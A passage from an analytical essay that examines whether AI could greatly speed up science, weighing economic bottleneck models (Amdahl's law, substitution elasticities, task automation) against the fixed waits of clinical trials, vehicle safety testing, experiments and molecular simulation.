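Amdahl's law is the case r = −1, where the equation becomes 1/Y = a/K + (1 − a)/L. Each unit of progress then takes a fixed amount of time plus an amount that thinking can shorten. Setting a = 0.4, to match the project that spends four of its ten years waiting, again gives a limit of 2.5. With the same a, the limit rises to almost 10 at r = −0.4 and about 98 at r = −0.2. Progress has a limit whenever r is negative, but that limit could be low enough to rule out "a century in a decade" or too high to matter.

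A slow stage can hold research back without setting a limit on it. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide science into four stages (finding a question, having an idea, designing something and testing it) and multiply the productivity of each to get the productivity of the whole. If testing becomes half as productive, so does science as a whole, which is why they call a poor stage a bottleneck. But a thousandfold improvement in design also makes science a thousand times as productive, even if testing hasn't improved. Forecasters who agree that science has bottlenecks may therefore still disagree about whether those bottlenecks limit how productive it can become.

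The two-input equation also leaves out delay. With r at −0.2, a field might produce results up to 32 times as fast, but any project that includes a four-year trial would still take at least four years. W therefore matters more than r for predicting when a particular invention will arrive.

### Do estimates from factories apply to AI research?

Much of the argument about r concerns the software feedback loop, where K is the fixed stock of computing power available for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other. They fitted two versions of the equation and got different results.

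Without a reliable direct measurement, people borrow estimates from elsewhere. As an illustration, Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is 0.7. This corresponds to an r of about −0.4 and a limit of about six times today's pace. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought reports that estimates of r across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit anywhere from just under 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

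Davidson doubts that such figures carry over to AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas the feedback loop would multiply the amount of thinking by many powers of ten. The data also show the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

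Davidson also expects r to look less negative over longer periods, because people reorganise. For example, a factory that suddenly doubles its staff has idle workers until it changes how it uses its machines. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks.

Davidson's best argument is that K would not stay fixed. Computing power matters only because it lets researchers run experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

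The argument works less well outside computing. A better algorithm reduces the computing needed to test other algorithms, but it does not make a mouse age faster. AI research also has delays, since training each new generation of a model could take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats training time as one of two major obstacles to the loop, along with limited computing power, and finds plausible ways around both.

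Davidson guesses that r lies between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. He thinks the exact value within that range matters little until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, though, a thousandfold increase already makes progress about three times as fast at 0 as at −0.2. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a year. He also warns that he wrote the piece quickly and could easily change his mind.

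A commenter on the piece raised a problem that affects both sides. The limit is a multiple of today's pace, and calculating it requires an assumption about how scarce each input is now. In a world with today's computers but only one slow AI researcher, an economist could apply the same equation with the same weights and conclude that unlimited genius would speed up progress only a few times over. The real world already moves far faster than that limit. A forecaster therefore needs evidence for the values of both *a* and *r*, and setting *a* at 0.5 is only a convenience.

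### How much of the work must AI take over?

AI might master some kinds of thinking long before others, which a model that divides research into only thinking and experiments can't show. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks instead. In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The parameter θ (theta) measures this last factor. It works like r in the two-input equation, and θ = −1 corresponds to Amdahl's law.

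Researchers in his model have a fixed budget and can move money to whichever tasks are slow. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending. If everything in the other third, including machines, buildings and materials, became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast with θ at −1. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of 1.5, because the remaining tasks made up two thirds of the original cost. Another factor of 1.5 comes from spending the freed third of the budget on those tasks. If AI could improve only half of the non-wage tasks, because a telescope or a centrifuge gains little from intelligence, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast.

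The limit is much higher when AI also takes over work that people do now. If infinitely capable machines did a quarter of today's human tasks as well as their own, progress could be at most 4 times as fast. If they did 90 percent, the limit would be 225 times. Jones concludes that how many things AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. To make progress ten times as fast with θ at −1, AI must take over at least about half of the human tasks, however capable it is. If it took over 60 percent, the machines would have to be about a hundred times as productive as today's. If it took over 80 percent, they would have to be about ten times as productive.

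The 225-fold limit holds only if money can speed up the tasks that remain after AI has taken over 90 percent of human tasks. Those remaining tasks make up a fifteenth of today's budget. Amdahl's law gives a factor of 15, and spending the whole budget on them multiplies that by another 15. More money can pay for more technicians, but it can't shorten a four-year trial to two years. If all the remaining tasks were waits like that, the second factor would disappear and the limit would be 15.

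In earlier work, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. They used differences among the people on research teams, so the result may not apply to machines. Jones also argues from history. Inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis takes his computer a minute and would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anywhere near that much. He expects huge gains from AI in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

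### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, where they call the slow tasks "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a 2026 working paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, calculates what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, infinitely productive software would raise total output by about 2 percent.

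They repeat the calculation for everything a remote worker could do at a computer, which they take to be a third of output. With an elasticity of 0.3, their preferred value, output rises only 18 percent. With 0.5 it rises 50 percent, and with 0.75 it more than triples. They take 0.3 from a review of studies of how well labour and capital replace each other, but the more recent studies they cite find values from 0.4 to 0.7. They also use computers as evidence. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of income that businesses pay for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. We would expect this if computers had become plentiful and other things were now the constraint.

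These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. When Jones and Tonetti let automation spread and also speed up the production of new ideas, the results depend mostly on how fast it spreads. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. The model is no longer realistic when incomes become infinite, but the result still shows that weak links alone do not guarantee slow growth.

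The estimates of past automation are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti made them by asking ChatGPT which tasks people and machines had performed in each period, a method they call "heroic". From these estimates, they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across private business. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

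In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects that new ideas in their model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim innovation at the tasks holding them back. He also suggests treating AI as a growing population of digital workers, since the slow growth of human labour is the main drag in the model. He admits that such changes are much easier to propose than to model.

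Weak links limit the benefits of AI more than the harm it can do. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, someone can do great damage by breaking just one link. A criminal with an AI that was superhuman only at software could attack banks or a virology laboratory, even while other tasks kept the economy from growing much faster.

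### Slow fields and the average

Benjamin Jones thinks slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields then hold back the economy, because people need food, housing and medical care as well as software. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress, by contrast, is an average across fields.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of all fields made a century of progress in a decade while the other half kept to their usual pace. If ordinary progress raises productivity by 1.25 percent a year, productivity would rise to 3.46 times its starting level in the fast half and 1.13 times in the slow half. A plain average of the two is 2.30, equivalent to about 67 years of ordinary progress. A harmonic mean, which corresponds to Amdahl's law and gives low values more weight, is 1.71, or about 43 years. Even on this measure, the slow fields would greatly reduce the gain but the economy would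 still advance more than four times as fast as usual.

Neither average helps much in predicting when a particular invention will arrive. A new material could arrive early while medicine lagged, provided that its development didn't depend on medicine. The material's arrival depends on the waiting time within its own project, which may not be fixed.

Coey's point about incentives also applies here. Once AI makes thinking fast, researchers can save little more time except by cutting W. They could use AI to plan overlapping trials, build more equipment to avoid queues, or replace an experiment with a simulation. If they cut the four years of waiting in the earlier example to two, the project could run five times as fast as today instead of 2.5. A forecaster who relies on the limit of 2.5 needs a reason why each part of those four years can't be shortened. Such a reason is easy to give for a trial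 that has to observe patients for a set number of years, but much harder for a queue at a laboratory or a regulator's office.

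## Which real-world tests cannot be hurried?

A forecaster can treat a wait as fixed only if more money, more staff or a change in the rules would not shorten it. Amodei lists five things that limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, which sets the pace of experiments on cells, animals and machines. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists already have more theories than their measurements can choose between, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems are too complex to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Fourth, people limit progress through laws, habits and their refusal to let researchers harm anyone. Fifth,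 physical laws make some things impossible, such as travelling faster than light.

Amodei regards only physical laws as absolute limits. He expects AI to find ways around the others over time, for example by developing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment, or by helping to create places where trials involve less bureaucracy.

Some items on his list are limits rather than delays. A chaotic system stays unpredictable however long anyone waits, and the speed of light limits what engineers can build more than when they can build it. Missing data causes a delay when someone must first build the instrument to collect it. To estimate W, the years of waiting in T = W + C/s, it helps to ask whether each wait comes from nature, a shortage of equipment or people, or the rules and habits of institutions.

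### Nature, shortages and rules

Several writers on AI and biomedicine have collected figures for such waits. They include Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), and Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*

| Wait | How long it takes | Main cause | Source |
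|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a treatment for ageing extends life | Decades | Nature | Teslo |
| Following patients in a late-stage osteoporosis trial | 3 to 5 years | Nature, and the number of patients | Teslo |
| Breeding mice with the right genes | Many months | Nature | Blekhman |
| Recruiting people for a clinical study | Years | Shortage of suitable patients | Blekhman |
| Winning a research grant | 12 to 18 months | Rules | Blekhman |
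| Getting ethics approval | 50 to 138 days on average | Rules | Hebenstreit and colleagues |
| Going from submission to publication in a journal | 91 to 639 days | Rules | Hebenstreit and colleagues |

The only waits that cannot be shortened are those set by natural processes, and even those are fixed only for a particular test. Metal under load at high temperature slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. Testing a part's creep for 100,000 hours under its real working conditions takes more than eleven years. The length of a fatigue test, which measures cracking from repeated loading, depends partly on the machine. At 20 loads a second, ten million loads take six days and a billion take 19 months. A faster machine would finish sooner, but at a high enough speed the metal would heat up and change the result. A stronger radiation source shortens tests of radiation damage by delivering the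 same dose in less time, although the damage can vary with the dose rate. Testing a crop that gives one harvest a year through five seasons of weather in one field takes five years. Planting it in fifty fields lets the breeder test it in more soils and climates but doesn't make the next season come sooner.

Large instruments take years mainly because they need money, parts and skilled people. The council of CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam went round it in 2008. Factories are slow to build for similar reasons. Concrete needs time to harden, but that takes up only a small part of most building schedules.

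Waits imposed by rules often involve very little work. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review of a paper took 17 weeks and another in which a reviewer spent about six hours on each round. An AI that did those six hours of work in a minute would hardly shorten the 17 weeks if the paper still sat in the same queue.

Blekhman describes how Capable, a San Francisco start-up, removed waits of this kind. The company announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own mouse facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The mice react no faster than before, so a 24-hour experiment can only show what a drug does within a day.

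### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Some tests take a long time because the events they measure are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven.

Call the chance of a death in any one mile p. A car with that death rate gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than p, a tester needs enough miles to push this probability down to 5 percent. That happens when pn is about 3, so

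n ≈ 3/p.

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The formula includes the death rate and the level of confidence, but not the designer's skill. Suppose a brilliant engineer builds a car that will never kill anyone. After ten million miles it will have caused no deaths, but the same would be true about nine times out of ten of a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver, so distinguishing the two cars requires more miles.

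A better design does help in two other ways. It avoids deaths that would lengthen the test, since a single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. It also helps testers prove that the car is safer than human drivers, which is a stronger claim. If a car kills 20 percent less often than human drivers do, Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving it is safer. By the same formula, a car that kills half as often as human drivers would need about a tenth of that. But even the safest car could not pass in fewer than 275 million miles on its driving record alone.

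More cars shorten the calendar time. At Kalra and Paddock's pace, 4,000 cars would finish the 275 million miles in less than four months. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now runs about that many cars. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, 50 million of them in the previous three months, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Clubic, 2026). At that quarterly rate, the fleet would take about sixteen months to cover 275 million miles.

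Reaching the number doesn't settle the question, however. An Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), mentions a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind and fell into the road, where another car struck him. The human figure of 1.09 includes every death on the road, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to include this one, even though Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong. If there have been no other deaths and none follow, the fleet needs 435 million miles, which it would reach around April 2027. Waymo's miles also come mostly from city streets, whereas the human figure covers all American roads.

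The formula also assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test. In a December 2025 mailing-list post called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher wrote that this assumption is normally wrong, but that the calculation is still useful because a claim that fails even under such ideal conditions is plainly too optimistic. Faster engineering makes the problem worse. If AI produced a new version of the driving software every week, Waymo's whole fleet would drive each version less than four million miles before the next one replaced it. That is about a seventieth of the distance the test for deaths requires, though it almost matches the 3.9 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's formula gives for injuries, which are some seventy times as common as deaths.

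There is already good evidence about injuries. Clubic reports that researchers at an American insurers' institute found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile among Waymo's cars than among human drivers, based on 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. A forecaster should therefore expect evidence about common harms years before evidence about rare ones, even for the same machine.

In principle the 11 billion miles could be driven quickly, since Americans drive that far in about a day and a half. Testers can't match that pace without putting an unproven car on every road in the country, so the delay comes from caution and the size of the test fleet. But a larger fleet would not speed up the discovery of faults that appear with age. If a part fails only after ten years of use, a million cars would take just as long to reveal it as a hundred.

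Engineers also have evidence besides driving. The mailing-list researcher points out that nobody would develop such a vehicle without first taking many precautions, and has worked with colleagues on how much the miles driven add to the confidence engineers already have.

### What holds up a drug trial?

Companies test a new drug in three main stages. In Phase I they check its safety in a small group, in Phase II they look for signs that it works, and in Phase III they usually compare it with existing treatment in a much larger group. For each phase they have to get permission, find patients, treat them and follow them until the results appear.

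In Phase III, follow-up can take years for the same reason that cars need so many miles. A drug for osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle, has to prevent fractures, and fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk. Teslo, a co-founder of a project to make trials faster and more numerous, reports that these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years. Following 10,000 people for five years, or 16,000 for three, provides about 50,000 person-years of evidence. A company could in theory collect as much in one month by enrolling 600,000 people, but the trials already cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and a month might be too short for the drug to strengthen anyone's bones.

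Amodei and Teslo disagree about whether better drugs would make trials much faster. Amodei thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. He expects drugs with large effects to pass trials quickly, and allows about a year per drug from start to finish.

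Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Osteoporosis is her main example. Rats lose bone after researchers remove their ovaries, much as women do after menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. Almost 84 percent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58 percent across all diseases. The trials still take years, and only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

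Her example shows that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten the trial that has to confirm it. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's claim about large effects, because a success rate measures how often drugs work, not how well. A drug could be almost certain to prevent a fifth of fractures and still need an enormous trial. The car calculation partly supports Amodei, since a car that halves deaths needs about a tenth as many miles of testing as one that cuts them by 20 percent. But a trial of even a perfect osteoporosis drug would have to run until enough people in the comparison group had broken a bone. Amodei's figure of a year is therefore more plausible for a disease that kills or disables within months than for one that develops over decades.

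Institutions add delays that have nothing to do with the drug. In the United States, a Phase I trial typically needs an ethics board's approval and an application to the Food and Drug Administration. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval, after which the organisers notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. Teslo writes that Australian sites can start giving patients the drug about twice as fast, though her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. She also describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials. She thinks the science was good enough and blames the delay on data scattered among companies, poor funding and a slow, opaque approval process.

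Companies are also less likely to start trials that take a long time. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment in it by 7 to 23 percent. If so, a forecaster who adds up only the length of the trials will be too optimistic about diseases whose treatments take a long time to test, because fewer companies will be working on them.

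Early trials can show researchers how to improve a treatment as well as whether it works. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026) gives the example of CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells called T cells from a patient, alter them to recognise a cancer and put them back. The first versions killed tumour cells in the laboratory, but by tracking the cells in small trials, often with fewer than ten people, researchers found that in patients they recognised the cancer but soon disappeared. They then added a second activation signal to the cells, and in 2011 reported a patient in whom the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and survived for months. Regulators approved the first such treatment in 2017. Teslo calls this the result of nearly two decades of clinical studies, though by her own dates the first tests in people took place in the mid-2000s, about twelve years before the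 approval.

Better thinking might have saved some of those years. Immunologists had known for decades that T cells need a second signal to keep working, and the first versions lacked it. But the researchers were surprised by how well such a small dose of the improved cells worked, and they could learn that only from a patient. Rules also slowed the work. Even a study of a handful of patients often has to make its cells in a facility that meets mass-production standards, which can cost millions of dollars. These delays aren't biologically necessary, but they are the hardest part of W to forecast because a government could change such a rule in a year or keep it for thirty.

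### How much faster could a whole project go?

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of AI on a complete biomedical research project. They divided it into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and publishing it. They treated running the experiment as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

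They then searched five years of literature, up to March 2025, and collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or very large. From the low group, they estimated that current AI could make physical and cognitive work about twice as fast. From the high group, they chose 25-fold for physical work and 100-fold for cognitive work as the speed-ups that far more capable systems might achieve.

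The large figures come from narrow tasks. One AI system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in eight minutes. The researchers compared this with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors had reported. A mobile robot did 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. At half a day each by hand, these would have taken almost a year, so the robot was about 40 times as fast. But much of this speed came from handling 16 samples together and working through the night, and a single experiment may not have finished any sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out this difference and acknowledge that journals may favour impressive results. Some of the figures also come from companies that sell the technology.

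To see what the speed-ups would do to a whole project, they used a version of T = W + C/s that gives laboratory work its own speed-up. Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments, of which three months are biological waiting that nobody can shorten. Doubling the speed of everything else cuts the project from 36 months to 19.5. With the larger speed-ups it takes

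24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months,

which is ten times as fast. If only the cognitive work speeds up, the project still takes just over a year.

The tenfold result depends heavily on the three fixed months, which the researchers chose as an illustration. Those months make up 8 percent of the original project and 83 percent of the accelerated one. If six months were fixed instead, the accelerated project would take about six and a half months, which is less than six times as fast as today.

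The result also assumes that ethics approval and publication can go a hundred times as fast, since both count as cognitive work. In the study's own survey, eight senior biomedical researchers, each of whom had led or coordinated a study in a leading journal, reported how long one of their projects had taken. The average was 72 months, including 20 months of running experiments and 16 months of ethics approval and publication. If those 16 months stayed the same and everything else went a hundred times as fast, the average project would take about 17 months, which is only four times as fast, even with no biological waiting. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because publication includes revision work that could also go faster, and other scientists can read a preprint long before the journal prints the paper.

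The researchers also asked the panel whether the 100-fold and 25-fold figures were plausible for each task in their own projects. Some members skipped a question.

| Task | Too high | Plausible | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing what is known | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Forming a hypothesis | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Designing the experiment | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Running the experiment | 7 | 1 | 0 |
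| Analysing the data | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Interpreting the results | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Writing the paper | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Publishing it | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A panel of eight can show very little about what biomedical researchers in general believe. The formula for failure-free driving also applies here. If eight people picked at random all agree, we can be 95 percent confident only that at least 69 percent of the whole group would. If seven of the eight agree, the figure falls to 53 percent. These eight were not picked at random, and we can learn almost nothing from an even split such as the one on publishing. The survey also measured opinions about future AI, on which a successful immunologist has no special authority, and one member expected to be wrong about most of the predictions.

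The panel is more useful on where time goes in a laboratory. One member had to take blood from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after treatment. The eight members' ratings of how much biological and physical time limits would hold AI back covered the whole scale, from "insignificant" to "crucial". We would expect this spread if W differs greatly from project to project, and it is a reason not to apply one figure to all of biomedicine. The members agreed more about how quickly scientists could absorb new tools. Six called this a major or crucial limit, and two called it a moderate one.

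Some of the time they described was avoidable. One member's team spent 12 months of experiments trying to optimise the wrong thing, which better judgement at the start could have prevented. The same person doubted that an AI with judgement no better than a human's would have noticed the mistake, and warned that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than people do.

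## How much testing can better reasoning and simulation replace?

The estimates of waiting time so far mostly assume that researchers will still need today's experiments, but a better reasoner might need fewer of them. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that Amdahl's law limits the speedup when the waits are fixed, but argue that better thinking can also shorten the waits.

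Sometimes old observations already contain the answer. A quicker test, or many rough tests run in parallel, may be as reliable as a slow one. One complicated experiment can answer several questions if someone can untangle the results. Engineers with ten plausible theories can sometimes skip the tests by building a device that works whichever theory is true. People already vary how much they plan and how much they test. Software engineers experiment constantly because failures usually do little harm, whereas the makers of a space probe plan for years and equip it with many instruments that they can redirect from Earth.

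If a project needs n consecutive rounds of experiments, each lasting w years, the experiments take W = n × w years in total. Most of these proposals reduce n, and a few reduce w. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both. They argue that once experiments are the scarce input, it becomes worth using the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to design the best ones and analyse the results. They also expect simulation to replace many physical experiments in synthetic biology, materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body.

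AI systems can't yet design experiments freely. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), people have always specified the possible actions and measurements beforehand, and the AI has chosen among them. Computer models of the laboratory can show that a robot's planned movements are impossible, but not that the experiment will work.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, but much of the speed came from the equipment. The version finished in 2003 also covered only about 92 percent of the genome. Most of the rest was long repetitive stretches, which researchers could not complete until 2022, when they had machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

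Their other example is general relativity. Einstein first published a figure for the bending of starlight in 1911, and astronomers tested his prediction in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this eight-year wait delayed nothing, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Einstein's 1911 figure was only half the right one, but he corrected it in 1915, before anyone had measured the bending, which supports their case. But the oddity was known only because astronomers had spent many decades recording Mercury's position.

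### How much could an ideal reasoner learn from three pictures?

Yudkowsky made a bolder version of the argument in his May 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After about seven weeks they stop for ten years, and then a second message begins. People work out that the bits form pictures of another universe, and with a decade to think about each picture, they deduce much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as a serious rival to Newton's theory, by the third frame of a falling apple.

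He accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, so n bits can at best single out one of 2^n equally likely possibilities. Even within this limit, a small amount of data could identify one option among very many. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate of 10^33 possible drug-like molecules, and 110 yes-or-no answers would in principle be enough to pick out the best one.

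Experiments that give such informative answers are hard to find. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. Testing them separately could take 1,000 tests. A chemist could instead mix them into ten pools, with each compound in a different combination of pools, and test all ten pools at once. The combination of pools that kill the bacterium would identify the compound. This works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another. It also can't be scaled up to all drug-like molecules, because each pool would have to contain about half of them. Clever design can bring the number of tests much closer to the theoretical minimum, but how close depends on which experiments are possible.

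A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes a similar objection to the falling-apple example. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples half a metre apart would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A webcam would therefore show the apples falling side by side with no sign of attraction, which looks like evidence against Newton. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed 160-kilogram balls, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal adds that the example pictures in the post came from computer graphics programs that didn't include general relativity.

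Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider the theory, whereas titotal argues against giving it a high probability. For forecasting, how probable the AI should consider the theory matters more than whether it would think of it, because an engineer who has thought of ten theories still has to know which one to rely on. titotal also accepts that a real AI would have far more evidence than three pictures, and could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments.

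### "Thinkism" and the cost of exact calculation

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, he imagines that people recognise the first smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, and predicts that "not much" happens the next day. He argues that nobody has the data needed to explain ageing, and that thinking alone won't produce them. Like Amodei, he points out that nobody can rush experiments on living cells and that particle physicists need colliders. In another version of the essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that persistence often matters more than intelligence, since some researchers succeed by repeating an experiment until it works.

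Kelly agrees that AI will speed up science, perhaps a great deal, so he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much. Kelly gives no figures. He also argues that simulations don't avoid the wait, because researchers have to check them against real cells or atoms in real time. Researchers do have to wait for that first check, but they can then use the simulation for thousands of projects, which spreads the wait across all of them.

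Simulations of molecules still need checking against experiments, even though physicists have had the basic equation for electrons in molecules since 1926, because the computation needed to solve it exactly rises exponentially with the number of electrons. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest exact calculation up to that time. It covered a single magnesium atom, with 12 electrons that could occupy 100 states. There are about 10^15 ways to arrange them, and the calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 supercomputer nodes. Two such atoms together would have 24 electrons in 200 states, with about 6 × 10^30 possible arrangements, far too many even for a computer a million times as powerful.

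But few people need an exact answer. *Go Green* (2024) shows that chemists can get almost the same accuracy with a fraction of the computation, because only a tiny share of the arrangements affects the energy noticeably. For larger molecules, they use density functional theory, which replaces the individual electrons with their overall density. Doubling the number of electrons then requires about eight times as much computation. The theory would be exact if chemists knew one missing term, which they have to approximate.

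*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model called Skala that learns this term. Its average error on a standard set of problems, weighted by problem type, is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. Predicting experiments reliably usually requires an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size in the energy barrier of a reaction makes its predicted speed wrong by a factor of five, and an error of 2.8 makes it wrong by a factor of more than 100. Luise and colleagues say that computer searches with existing methods send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

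Skala was trained mainly on about 400,000 energy differences that came from slower, more accurate calculations rather than measurements. This is some evidence against Kelly's view, because it shows that computers can produce useful new data when the physical law is known and small examples are feasible to calculate.

Living cells are much harder to simulate. A human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, and a simulation that follows each one usually advances in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one day would take about 4 × 10^19 steps. Biologists use simplified models instead, and they need experiments to find out which simplifications are accurate enough.

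Prediction can also fail because small errors grow. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who thinks this limits how useful intelligence can be. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements ten times as precise would extend the forecast by less than a week, and measurements a thousand times as precise would extend it by only about 20 days.

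Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are near them. In Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, probably without considering vastly more factors. Sotala also argues that AI could learn a lot from existing records, as chess players do when they guess a grandmaster's next move and then look it up. But he thinks fields such as physics would probably still need new experiments.

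### Where calculation has already replaced tests

Kelly mocked a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves the protein folding problem within hours. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, solved an important part of that problem. In a blind contest, it predicted the shapes of most single proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. The contest used proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not published, so AlphaFold could not have looked up the answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it has since predicted more than 200 million structures, which might have taken millions of researcher-years to determine by experiment.

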